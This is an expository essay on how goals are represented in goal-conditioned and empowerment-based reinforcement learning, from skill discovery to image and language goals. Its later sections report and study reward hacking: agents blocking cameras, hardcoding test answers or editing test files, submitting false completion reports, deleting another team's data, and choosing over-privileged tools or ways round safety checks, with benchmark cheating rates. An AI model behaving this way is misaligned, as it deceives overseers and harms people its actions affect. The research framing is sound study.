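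When the decoder receives many continuous features, the information estimate can rise without any useful behaviour. Suppose two skills happen to leave one of the ant's knees at slightly different angles. The decoder learns to distinguish the skills by that angle, which rewards each skill for reproducing its angle more exactly. The reward rises as the decoder becomes more accurate, but the ant has no reason to walk. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) had already described this shortcut, in which an ant fully satisfies the objective by giving each skill its own set of joint angles.

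Ji and colleagues ran into the problem with the version of their decoder that most closely follows the definition of empowerment. It learns to identify a skill from the exact state where the skill began and a later state. With all 42 features, the decoder and the skills came to rely on tiny changes, and the option-seeking policy hardly moved the ant, although the estimated information was high. For the main 42-feature experiment, they instead trained the decoder on pairs of states from anywhere along a path, which gave it more varied examples.

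The decoder that failed with 42 features worked when it received only the ball's position or the cubes' positions. With the cubes, it did about as well as the other version, but with the ball, the ant didn't kick as far. Narrowing the features stopped the ant from making its skills distinguishable just by bending its knees, which was an easy way to gain information without doing anything useful.

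The results depended on the decoder as well as the choice of features. The original decoder's score compares two states by subtracting their embeddings. Ji and colleagues also tried a more flexible decoder that could combine the two states in any way. In the ball version, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares over all of training with the flexible decoder, compared with 539 with the original, and the flexible decoder's final skills barely moved the ball. In the 42-feature version, the flexible decoder produced higher estimates of empowerment but worse behaviour.

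As another safeguard, Ji and colleagues added random noise to the states when training the decoder in the robot experiments. The noise works like the tolerance in a goal test, because the decoder cannot use differences much smaller than the noise. In the earlier example of 1,024 skills that all place a block within 1 mm of the same point, noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm reduces the information from almost 10 bits to less than 0.01. Crafter needed no added noise because its inventory changes by whole items.

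Noise didn't prevent the failure with 42 features. The same noise level has to suit both distances in metres and joint angles, and a joint bend large enough to detect through the noise may still be useless. Ji and colleagues proved in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that a gap between information and usefulness is possible, and this failure is a practical example.

### Damage to the features left out

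Nothing in these agents' rewards discouraged them from changing features that the decoder did not receive. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, studied what happens to such features in small grid worlds. Each skill has one target feature, such as the agent's position or whether it has picked up a particular tool. The agent earns a decoder-based reward for controlling that target and a penalty for every other feature that differs between the start and end of the skill. It therefore learned some skills that fetch an object and then walk back to the starting position, because a change in position would have been penalized.

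An earlier method called DUSDi is meant to protect the other features by minimizing the information they carry about the skill. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that this does not stop the agent from changing them. If every skill knocks over a cup of coffee, the state of the cup carries no information about which skill the agent used, even though the coffee has spilled. The information therefore measures whether the agent's choice of skill makes a difference to a feature, not whether the agent damages it.

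This distinction affected the results. In one grid, the agent had to collect resources and reach a corner without stepping on any plants, but its reward did not depend on the plants. Agents using penalized skills completed the task and avoided the plants. Agents using DUSDi or ordinary skills earned the reward but stepped on plants.

In another grid, the agent had to walk through mud to reach a treasure, then clean itself in a puddle before it tracked mud over five or more cells. Only agents with penalized skills succeeded. The agent failed when Colaço Carr and colleagues kept the narrow targets but set the penalty to zero, so narrow targets alone did not prevent side effects. To use the penalty, designers had to list the features they wanted to protect.

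Restricting what each skill controls can increase an agent's control over the full state, because the agent can combine skills. In a grid of four rooms with a tool in each, penalized skills covered about three times as many states as ordinary skills when the agent used the same number of skills in a row. An agent with a separate skill for each tool can collect all four one after another, and the different combinations of collected tools account for many of the grid's states.

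### From empowerment rewards to ordinary goals

These skill-learning experiments rewarded agents for making their skills distinguishable, and Ji and colleagues also rewarded agents for finding states with more options. Ordinary goal-conditioned training rewards neither directly, so applying the results to it is an inference.

The inference is stronger for the skill policy, which has the same form as a goal-conditioned policy and also earns reward only through the chosen features. An ant trained to put a ball at specified positions would need to control its legs for the same reason as the ant that learned to kick. The robot arm tasks support this, because the arms learned to push, strike and grasp with no reward for empowerment. However, the researchers measured how often the arms succeeded and did not measure what else the arms changed.

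The problem of tiny movements is less likely to carry over to ordinary goal-reaching, because the designer fixes the distance or tolerance in advance. A robot cannot make a 1 mm movement count as reaching a target half a metre away.

The option-seeking policy is harder to apply to ordinary training, which has no counterpart to it. The cube-moving gripper waits behind the cubes before it has a skill to carry out. A goal-conditioned gripper would go there because its current goal requires moving a cube. Once the cube was in place, it would have no reason to stay unless another goal might follow. None of these experiments tested this by training the same robot on narrow goals and on broad goals, from the same starting positions and without an empowerment reward.

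Goal-reaching agents can still try many different behaviours while they are learning. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent with a single fixed goal and no reward for exploring. The agent heads for states whose learned embeddings resemble the goal's. Each failed attempt makes the embeddings of states along its path less similar to the goal's, so the agent tries somewhere else. Once it finds the goal, the embeddings along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, so the agent stops exploring and keeps returning by that route.

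## Goals given as full states, images or learned representations

Designers can choose goal features by hand if they know which ones matter. Otherwise, they can use the whole state as the goal or show the robot a photograph of the desired result. *What Can I Do Here?* (2021), a paper on learning robot skills from images, writes the full-state version as G = S. The goal map φ then keeps every feature of the state, so the robot has to match them all at once. On the robot's table, a goal of moving the block would also specify the lamp's setting, which of 8 positions the gripper ends in, and which side of the coin lands up.

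### What a photograph asks for

For an image goal, the goal map φ(s) gives the picture that the camera would take in state s. The picture includes everything in view, such as the arm's pose, the shadows and the lighting. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a robot-arm agent that takes goal images, warns that much of an image may be irrelevant to the intended behaviour, such as the lighting and the positions of other objects. A picture also omits parts of the full state, such as how fast the block is moving, whether the gripper's motor works and what lies behind the box.

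The simplest way to compare two pictures is pixel by pixel, but the resulting error can depend more on the lighting and the robot's arm than on the object the robot should move. Suppose the camera takes grey pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a black block covers 25 pixels of a white table. If the block is in the wrong place, 25 pixels are white that should be black and 25 are black that should be white, so the summed squared error is 50. Dimming the room by 15% produces an error of about 92, and an arm that covers 400 pixels can add as much as 800 if its pose is wrong. A robot trained to reduce this error would gain more by matching its own pose than by moving the block. Moving the block closer also wouldn't reduce the error until the block began to overlap its target.

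### Turning pixels into a distance

Between 2018 and 2020, several methods replaced pixel error with a learned measure. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced RIG, which trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. The reward is the negative distance between the lists for the current image and the goal image. In a test with several objects, RIG did better than a method that used the objects' true positions, probably because training on those positions could get stuck in local optima.

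DISCERN trains an embedding that lets its decoder pick the goal image out of a set of decoys. Skew-Fit (Vitchyr Pong and colleagues, 2019) chooses which goal images to practise on. Most images a robot has already seen show places near its starting point, so Skew-Fit gives rare images more weight when it draws goals from them. *Hierarchical Empowerment* describes this family of methods as working separately on the two parts of I(G;S). A more varied set of goals raises H(G), and a better policy lowers H(G|S).

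A learned distance may not reflect the features a designer cares about. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image, so a large shadow can affect the distance more than a small block does. *ROLL* (2020) therefore compares images object by object. It also notes that leading algorithms can fail when even simple distractors occasionally hide the object.

### Rewards that depend on the camera

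A robot with an image goal succeeds when its camera image matches the goal image, regardless of what is actually on the table. Suppose the goal image shows a table with a box on it and no block. The robot could put the block away, but it could also push the block behind the box or, if it can reach the camera, turn the camera towards a similar scene. The camera's direction is part of the state, and φ has the same value whether the robot moves the camera or changes the world, as long as the resulting picture is the same.

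Some robots have a camera that moves with them. The simulated arm in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has one near its gripper, and its goals are masks that mark the pixels belonging to a target object. The arm can change where the object appears in the image without touching it. This is harmless when the task is to reach the object, because the arm gets the right view by approaching it. If the task were to move the object, a change in the camera's view could be mistaken for a change in the object's position.

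*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing agents from earning reward in unintended ways, describes an agent that blocks a camera in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. There are two blocks, and the episode ends once the camera records a block entering the hole. The agent pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, so the episode continues and it can collect more than one reward. Collecting a second reward raises the agent's total as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

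Camera Dropbox resembles the problem with image goals, but differs because its reward comes from the blocks and the camera only determines when the episode ends. The main experiment uses value iteration to calculate the best policy exactly. It therefore shows that blocking the camera increases the reward, but not that a robot would discover this strategy while learning.

Larger systems have had related problems. For a household-robot competition, Team KuzHum penalized its robot 5 points for every step in which the arm blocked the camera (*HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)*, 2024). *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, lets an image classifier supply the reward, but the robot can learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. One of the package's remedies is to add every state the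 robot visits to the classifier's examples of failure and retrain the classifier after each round.

A robot can also exploit a camera-based reward without hiding anything. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer received the instruction and eight frames of each attempt, and estimated the probability of success. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

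Luo and colleagues explain this by comparing the scores of different failures. Most failed attempts barely moved anything and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training replaced some of the low-scoring failures with it. To fix this, they re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction did not name back in its original position, and scored those frames. Wrong-drawer openings then rose by only 1.9 points. In effect, the fix removes the other drawers from φ. A goal photograph would have shown which drawer to open, so an image goal avoids this confusion unless the two drawers are close under its learned distance.

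### Learning how much each feature counts

If a full-state goal asks for too much, training could learn which parts of it to take seriously. The adaptive-variance variant from Choi and colleagues does this by learning the width of the Gaussian decoder for each feature. For a feature with variance v, the decoder's log-probability is

−error²/(2v) − ½ log v + constant.

Averaged over many attempts, this is highest when the variance v equals the average squared error. So v shrinks for features that usually end up close to their goal values and grows for features that usually end up far from them, which gives those features less weight.

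In the two-dimensional version of Choi and colleagues' wind test, Windy PointMass, random forces push a point along one dimension. The learned variance was 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the windy one, so the reward penalized a squared error in the calm dimension about 4.5 times as heavily as an equal one in the windy dimension. In a ten-dimensional version, the learned weights shifted effort towards what the agent could control, and it learned to reach goals in a calm dimension faster than an agent with fixed, equal weights.

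However, the variance measures how much the current policy misses, and wind is only one reason for missing. A robot that has not yet learned to grasp will leave the block far from its goal position, while its gripper may already reach its own. The method would then give the block less weight and the gripper more, even though the block is controllable. This could slow down learning to grasp, which is the skill the robot lacks.

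### Learning the range of achievable goals

*Hierarchical Empowerment* adjusts the goals themselves. Its objective, Goal-Conditioned Empowerment, is the lower bound on mutual information from ordinary goal-reaching,

H(G) + E[log q(g|sₙ)],

where sₙ is the state after n actions and q is the Gaussian decoder with a fixed width. Here, training also changes the goal prior, so H(G) is no longer a constant. The goals fill a box uniformly, and a second policy chooses the centre and width of the box along each dimension, given the starting state.

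Training alternates between two objectives. The goal-conditioned policy learns to reach goals inside the current box and just outside it, which raises the second term of the formula. The policy that chooses the box then adjusts it to the agent's current abilities. A bigger box has a higher H(G), but the second term falls if the box includes goals the agent cannot reach.

Suppose an agent on a line can stop exactly at any point within 10 m of its start, and goes as far as it can when a goal is farther away. With a decoder width of 1 m, the objective takes these values:

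| Goals lie within | Share of goals the agent can reach | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m of the start | All | 2.0 bits |
| 10 m of the start | All | 3.0 bits |
| 20 m of the start | Half | −8.0 bits |

The 5 m box gives a loose bound because its goals leave out most of what the agent can do. In the 20 m box, all goals more than 10 m to the right are redundant because they have the same result, and so are all goals more than 10 m to the left. The agent misses the distant ones by so much that the bound is useless. The best box gives 3.1 bits and extends to about 11.4 m, slightly past the agent's reach, because goals just out of range are penalized only a little.

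The method works only where achievable goals fill a box. In a maze, the box stops growing at the walls. Images fit a box even less well, since almost no combination of pixel values is a picture the camera could take. The method also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. In the experiments, the designers limited the goals by hand to the position of the robot's torso, so the agent learned how far its goals should extend but not which features they should specify.

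Within those limits, the method solved small navigation tasks that three earlier skill-learning methods could not. The paper also describes a stack of several agents, in which the goals of each level serve as the actions of the level above. A simulated ant controlled by four such levels learned to reach goals across an area of 800 × 800 units, where the longest trips took more than 13 minutes.

### Separating what the agent can affect from noise

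Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, asked which features an agent would learn to represent if it had no goals from a designer and only maximized empowerment. They divide the state into three parts, s = (y, w, e), whose changes follow

p(s′|s,a) = p(y′|y,w,a) p(w′|w) p(e′|e).

- The agent's actions affect y. For the robot at its table, y includes the block, the lamp and the gripper.
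- The agent cannot affect w, but w influences what its actions do to y. Daylight is an example if the robot's camera needs it.
- The agent cannot affect e, and e has no influence on y. The coin is an example.

They call y and w together the control-relevant features, x = (y, w).

The decoder in the analysis, q(z | f(s₀), b(s₊)), infers the skill z from a forward representation f of the starting state s₀ and a backward representation b of a later state s₊. The forward representation groups states that offer the same control over the future, such as two maze positions that differ only in the colour of the walls. The backward representation groups states that the agent reaches in the same way. Suppose a robot walks up to a door that is randomly either open or locked. The same behaviour leads to both states, so b groups them together. But the open door gives the robot more options, so f separates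 them.

Bastankhah and colleagues recommend representing goals with the backward representation b, because if the same policies lead to two states, training a policy to reach one also trains it to reach the other. Used this way, b would be a learned goal map φ.

Their central theorem states that at least one empowerment-maximizing set of skills ignores e. As with the coin on the robot's table, e itself carries no information about the skill. For any fixed starting state, the chain rule therefore gives

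I(Z;S₊) = I(Z;X₊|E₊),

where E₊ and X₊ are the later values of e and x. It remains to show that reacting to e cannot increase this information.

For any set of skills that reacts to e, let e* be the later value of e for which the skills are easiest to tell apart. Each skill can be replaced with one that does not depend on e but randomizes its actions as if e were on its way to e*. Since e has no influence on x, the new skills produce the same distribution of x that the old ones produced when the later value was e*. They therefore carry at least as much information as the old skills did on average. The new skills may depend on the time elapsed as well as on x, but a known result about decision processes shows that skills that don't depend on time can produce the same long-run outcomes.

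### Why the theorem needs a minimality assumption

The theorem does not rule out equally good skills that react to noise. Suppose the robot sees a coin land halfway through each attempt, and it has two skills. The first puts the block on the left after heads and on the right after tails, and the second does the reverse. A decoder that receives both the block's position and the coin's result can always identify the skill, so the skills carry 1 bit. Two skills that simply put the block on the left or the right also carry 1 bit, but the decoder can identify them without the coin. With the coin-reading skills, the decoder's representation has to include the coin's result.

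Bastankhah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent chooses policies whose actions depend on the state as little as possible, and that the representations keep only what the decoder needs. Under these assumptions, and if the noise can always move from any value to any other, neither f nor b depends on e. However, their formal definition of a minimal policy compares only policies that produce the same distribution of later full states, so it does not exclude the coin-reading skills, which produce a different distribution from the simple ones. The proof in effect uses the stronger assumption that, among all optimal skills, the agent prefers those that ignore the noise.

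Bastankhah and colleagues used an existing skill-learning method called METRA in three simulated environments and added random values that drifted over time and affected nothing else. The agents ignored this noise, although nothing in the training required them to.

| Environment | Original state values | Added noise values |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 2 | 5 |
| Four-legged ant | 29 | 10 |
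| Kitchen seen through a camera | 64 × 64 × 3 | 10 × 10 × 3 |

They then varied one input at a time and measured how much the learned representation changed. In all three environments, it changed at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant inputs than with the noise. In the maze, even much larger networks, which had room to store the noise, left it out of the representation. Agents that later learned a task from these representations earned more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy input.

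How an agent gathers experience affects this result. An earlier method, AC-State, learns a representation by predicting the agent's actions from pairs of observations. When Bastankhah and colleagues trained it on data from a policy that partly followed the noise, its representation kept the noise too.

Real cameras pose a harder problem than the kitchen test. The noise in that test was added as separate values, whereas a change in lighting alters the same pixels that show the block. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but a camera with a blocked view does not capture it.

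### Keeping everything controllable

A designer might want a learned goal space to keep the features that matter as well as ignore noise. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the backward representation distinguishes every pair of control-relevant states under two conditions. The control-relevant features must change deterministically, and for any two of their values, there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach either one in exactly n steps. In 50 random five-state worlds that met these conditions, no two states shared a backward representation. They also show that without such conditions, f and b together can miss a relevant difference.

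If w changes deterministically, every state reached n steps after a given start has the same value of w. The conditions therefore limit the guarantee to features the agent can change, which excludes those like daylight that affect its actions but are outside its control.

If we used such a representation as the goal map φ for the robot's table, it would drop the coin and keep the block, the lamp and the gripper. The robot would have 64 goals instead of the 4 that specify only the block. The lamp would count as much as the block, because the representation is based on what the robot can change, not on what anyone wants.

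This could also reward harmful control. If the robot can break its gripper, its behaviour determines whether the gripper is broken, so the representation distinguishes a broken gripper from a working one. A goal drawn from this space could then specify a broken gripper. If goals specified only the block, the robot would protect its gripper. Nobody in these experiments trained an agent to reach goals in the learned space, so this follows from the theory but has not been observed.

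Bastankhah and colleagues see the representation's breadth as an advantage. They compare it with bisimulation, which groups states that lead to the same rewards now and later. When they trained a bisimulation method in the maze with a reward that depended only on the x coordinate, its representation became much less sensitive to y. That suits an agent that will only ever need x, but not one that may later have to reach a particular y value. A designer who wants to limit what the agent controls would prefer the narrower representation.

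Whether a feature counts as noise also depends on the agent's abilities. If the robot had a longer arm that could reach the coin, the coin would move from e to y. A goal space learned in this way grows as the agent becomes able to control more, whereas a designer has to update a hand-chosen one.

### Describing a goal without changing the reward

A learned representation can affect the reward, as in RIG, or only change how the policy receives its goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) takes the second approach and describes a goal by its distance in steps from every state. In a row of three rooms, the third room becomes (2, 1, 0) because it is two steps from the first room, one from the second and none from itself. In general, the distance from s to g is log_γ V(s,g), where V(s,g) is the best discounted return for reaching g from s.

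Park and colleagues prove that this list contains enough information for an optimal policy, and that it is the same for any two observations of the same underlying state, such as photographs of one table under different lighting. The second proof assumes that success depends only on the underlying state. If the robot can switch the lamp on and off, the lamp would remain in the description, because reaching a table with the lamp on takes a different number of steps than reaching one with the lamp off.

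Large environments have too many states to list, so Park and colleagues train a network to estimate the distances and use its internal summary of the goal. On 13 simulated tasks with numerical states, this raised average success from 34% to 41% with one of the three learning algorithms they tried. It also helped in mazes that the agent saw through a camera. But on two visual button puzzles, agents using the summary never succeeded, while agents given the raw goal image succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. This is probably because the raw method overlays the current and goal images before processing them, which is impossible when the goal is summarized separately.

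Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the accuracy of these distances hardly mattered in mazes. Replacing the learned summary with exact distances made no clear difference in six of nine comparisons. When they corrupted the exact distances enough to partly reverse the order of faraway goals, success fell by about 5 or 6 points, which was within the margin of error. By contrast, giving the policy a richer encoding of the agent's own position raised success in one large maze from 32% to 84%.

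The corruption stayed fixed during training, so each goal kept the same code even when the codes misrepresented distances. A policy can learn what to do for each code as long as different goals have different codes. This fits the idea that a goal space matters mainly for which outcomes it distinguishes, although Sakib and colleagues tested only navigation, with numerical states and a fixed set of recorded experience.

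All these methods derive the description of a goal from the environment. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes the reverse, that the goal determines which differences between experiences count. It defines a goal as a ranking of possible distributions of experience, and calls each group of equally ranked distributions a telic state. For someone who only wants to get to the park, every route there belongs to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate one.

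This approach would leave out the lamp on the robot's table if the person cares only about the block, and include it if they also want light to read by. It can therefore exclude features that are controllable but unwanted, which representations learned from control alone cannot do. But it has to start from the person's preferences, and a designer who uses a photograph as a goal has not stated them.

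## Goals given in language

An instruction in words can leave out details that a photograph would specify. For example, "Put the block on the left" does not mention the lamp or the gripper. To use a sentence as a goal, a designer needs a test J(s,g) that equals 1 if state s satisfies instruction g and 0 if it does not. The instruction then stands for the set of states that pass the test.

On the robot's table, let two of the block's four places be on the left. "Put the block on the left" accepts 64 of the 128 states, while a goal that specifies one exact place accepts 32. Other sentences concern things that no block position can express:

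- "Leave the lamp as it was" depends on the lamp's setting at the start as well as at the end.
- "Finish without using the gripper" depends on the route. The robot could grip the block or nudge it along with its arm, and both attempts could end in the same state.

The test for such sentences must cover the whole trajectory, unless the designer records in the state how the lamp started and whether the gripper has closed.

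Earlier, the robot knocked over a lamp because the route around it was one step longer. If the instruction ends with "and leave the lamp as it was", the shorter route earns nothing and the robot goes around. The extra words turn the lamp from an unused feature into a goal feature. They can also reward more control than the speaker intended. If someone else switches the lamp off during the attempt, the instruction could be scored by comparing the lamp's first and last settings, which rewards the robot for switching it back on, or by checking whether the robot touched the lamp, which does not.

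### Loose goals and a wide vocabulary

Suppose the robot receives one of four equally likely instructions: put the block on the left, on the right, at an end, or in the middle. Two of the four places in the row satisfy each instruction. Each place satisfies a different pair of instructions, so the four instructions together distinguish all four places. The goal map for a set of sentences is therefore the full list of verdicts, φ(s) = (J(s,g₁), …, J(s,g_N)).

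Training does not necessarily reward control over every distinction in this list. The robot can satisfy all four instructions with only two places, going to the first for "on the left" and "at an end" and to the third for the other two. It then always succeeds, and its behaviour carries 1 bit about the instruction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' lower bound for overlapping goals is also 1 bit here. If people combine the phrases, as in "on the left, at an end", only one place satisfies each sentence and the robot needs 2 bits of control.

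If the vocabulary has words for the lamp and for each gripper position, combined instructions can require all 6 bits of control that the robot has, even though half of all states still satisfy "put the block on the left". A designer who replaces coordinates with language can therefore make each goal less specific and still require the robot to learn to control more. Adding synonyms doesn't increase the control required, because they call for the same behaviour.

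### An agent that invented its own instructions

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an early agent of this kind. It controls a hand in a flat simulated world where each scene contains three objects, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. A small grammar produces 256 achievable goals, including "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". Animals grow when the hand brings them food or water, and plants grow when it brings them water.

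IMAGINE receives no instructions or external rewards. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver lists the sentences from a training set that are true of the final scene. IMAGINE stores these as examples of success and the other sentences it knows as failures. It uses both to train a network that outputs yes or no for any scene and sentence, a learned version of J(s,g). The network checks each object separately and outputs yes if at least one passes, so "grasp any blue thing" accepts every scene in which the hand holds something blue. These outputs are the reward for the agent's policy.

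The agent invents goals by swapping words. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ in one word, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It then turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a goal the caregiver never mentions. About 45% of the invented sentences described achievable goals. Others were meaningless or impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

On sentences the caregiver had withheld, the agent succeeded 76% of the time with invented goals and 51% without them. The benefit depended on a policy network that, like the verdict network, processed each object separately. With a network that processed the whole scene at once, the agent succeeded about 15% of the time with invented goals and 17% without.

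The caregiver described growing animals but never growing plants. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often, as it did for animals. The verdict network accepted only water for plants, and once the agent began to set itself plant-growing goals, it brought water more often. It had learned to control something the caregiver had never described. It also set itself goals it could not achieve, such as growing furniture. Because the agent invented goals by swapping words it already knew, it could not invent a goal about a feature it had no word for.

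### Judges as goal maps

IMAGINE's caregiver was a program that described every scene correctly. For most instructions, the judge is a person who looks at the result, a program that runs tests, or another model. The judge's verdict serves as φ, so training rewards control over it. The verdict depends on the evidence available to the judge, such as test results or the agent's closing report. As with a robot that turns its camera, two outcomes earn the same reward if they look the same to the judge.

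Programming tasks provide simple cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an environment in which an agent can pass without solving the problem. For example, the agent can write the expected answers to the test cases into its program, which exploits a gap in the judge's evidence, or edit the test files, which changes the judge.

Discounting makes such shortcuts more attractive on long tasks. Suppose the robot can place the block in six steps, for a return of 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or falsely report after one step that it has done so. The false report has a higher expected return unless the judge rejects at least 23% of such reports. If placing the block takes 20 steps, the judge has to reject at least 62%.

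A favourable judge is useful for almost any task, much as a working gripper is useful for almost any block goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader reliably earns language models reward under nearly any reward function, so they may come to do it in general as training scales up. The paper cites a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that reasoning about the grader increased over a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model.

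### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

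| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But all these models take instructions in language, so goals given in language evidently allow very different behaviour.

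Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than control over the verdict. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted 9,100 MB of data that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, but it damaged something that the goal left out, which is closer to knocking over the lamp than to deceiving a judge. The tests also examine finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of rewarding verdicts from other differences in training.

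*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolates the effect of the verdict more closely. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. These results fit the idea that agents aim for a favourable verdict. However, most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. An agent that cared only about the verdict would have avoided it, so some of the cheating was probably imitation.

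Adding a prohibition to the instruction should exclude the forbidden routes, just as "without using the gripper" does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest wording reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. Without a prohibition, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. A judge that checked only whether they passed would have rewarded the passes obtained by cheating as well as the legitimate ones.

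Measuring cheating also requires a judge. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the allowed scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, and uses another language model to search the records for such behaviour. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because this judge can miss cases.

### Access that the instruction does not mention

An instruction such as "tell me what is on my calendar tomorrow" leaves open which permissions the agent should use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied how agents make this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent had three narrow tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could complete the task. They counted how often an agent used a broader tool within five turns while a narrow one remained untried.

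Six of the eleven models chose a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary faults in the narrow tools, such as connection errors, made broader choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The faults had nothing to do with permissions, but an agent could reasonably suspect that they did, and broad access would then look like an instrumental feature.

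The models favoured some kinds of power over others. Qwen3.5-397B used more authority than necessary in 42.4% of the scenarios that offered a higher level of authority, in 45.7% of those that offered a way around a safety check, and in 13.1% of those where the broader tools only affected more users or systems. These agents mostly chose tools that removed obstacles to the task, whereas an agent that sought as much control as possible would presumably also have favoured tools that affected more users or systems.

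In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in tests of email, online shopping and file management. Their agents first chose a skill (a written guide to one kind of task) from a library of 20. The ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of these choices, nearly always by picking a skill with more authority than the request needed. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2%, chose correctly on 41.2%, and picked a skill with too little authority on the remaining 7.6%. It therefore erred towards more authority about seven times as often as towards less.

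Convenience could explain much of this. Li and colleagues designed the broader options to need fewer details, such as a folder or account name. They neither told the models to use the least authority possible nor showed them the authority levels. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) therefore describes the easiest option as the one with the most privilege. The robot knocked over the lamp for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues removed cases whose wording made the narrow tools look weak, so their results are harder to explain this way.

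In both benchmarks, the designers had already given the agents every tool. The agents used more access than they needed, but the tests did not examine whether they would obtain new access or keep it for later tasks. Reports of agents doing this exist, but they are weak evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 237 of them as unauthorized access and 49 as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the collection does not record how many tasks went smoothly.

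### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, proposed measuring such agents without using their goals at all. Their quantity is

effective empowerment = E[I(a_t; s₊ | s_t)],

where a_t is the agent's current action, s_t is the current state and s₊ is the full state at a random later moment. The average runs over the states that the agent visits. A single action takes the place of the goal or skill code. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, so the measure depends on agents facing varied tasks.

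Language agents do not observe the state directly. They read text, and "the agent is at (1,2)" may describe the same state as "located at x=1, y=2". Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, therefore works in three steps:

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.
2. A network learns to pick out the real later observation from decoys taken from other runs. It does this once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together.
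3. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

In small text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can be calculated exactly, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the same grid position could be described in different words, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for simple counting.

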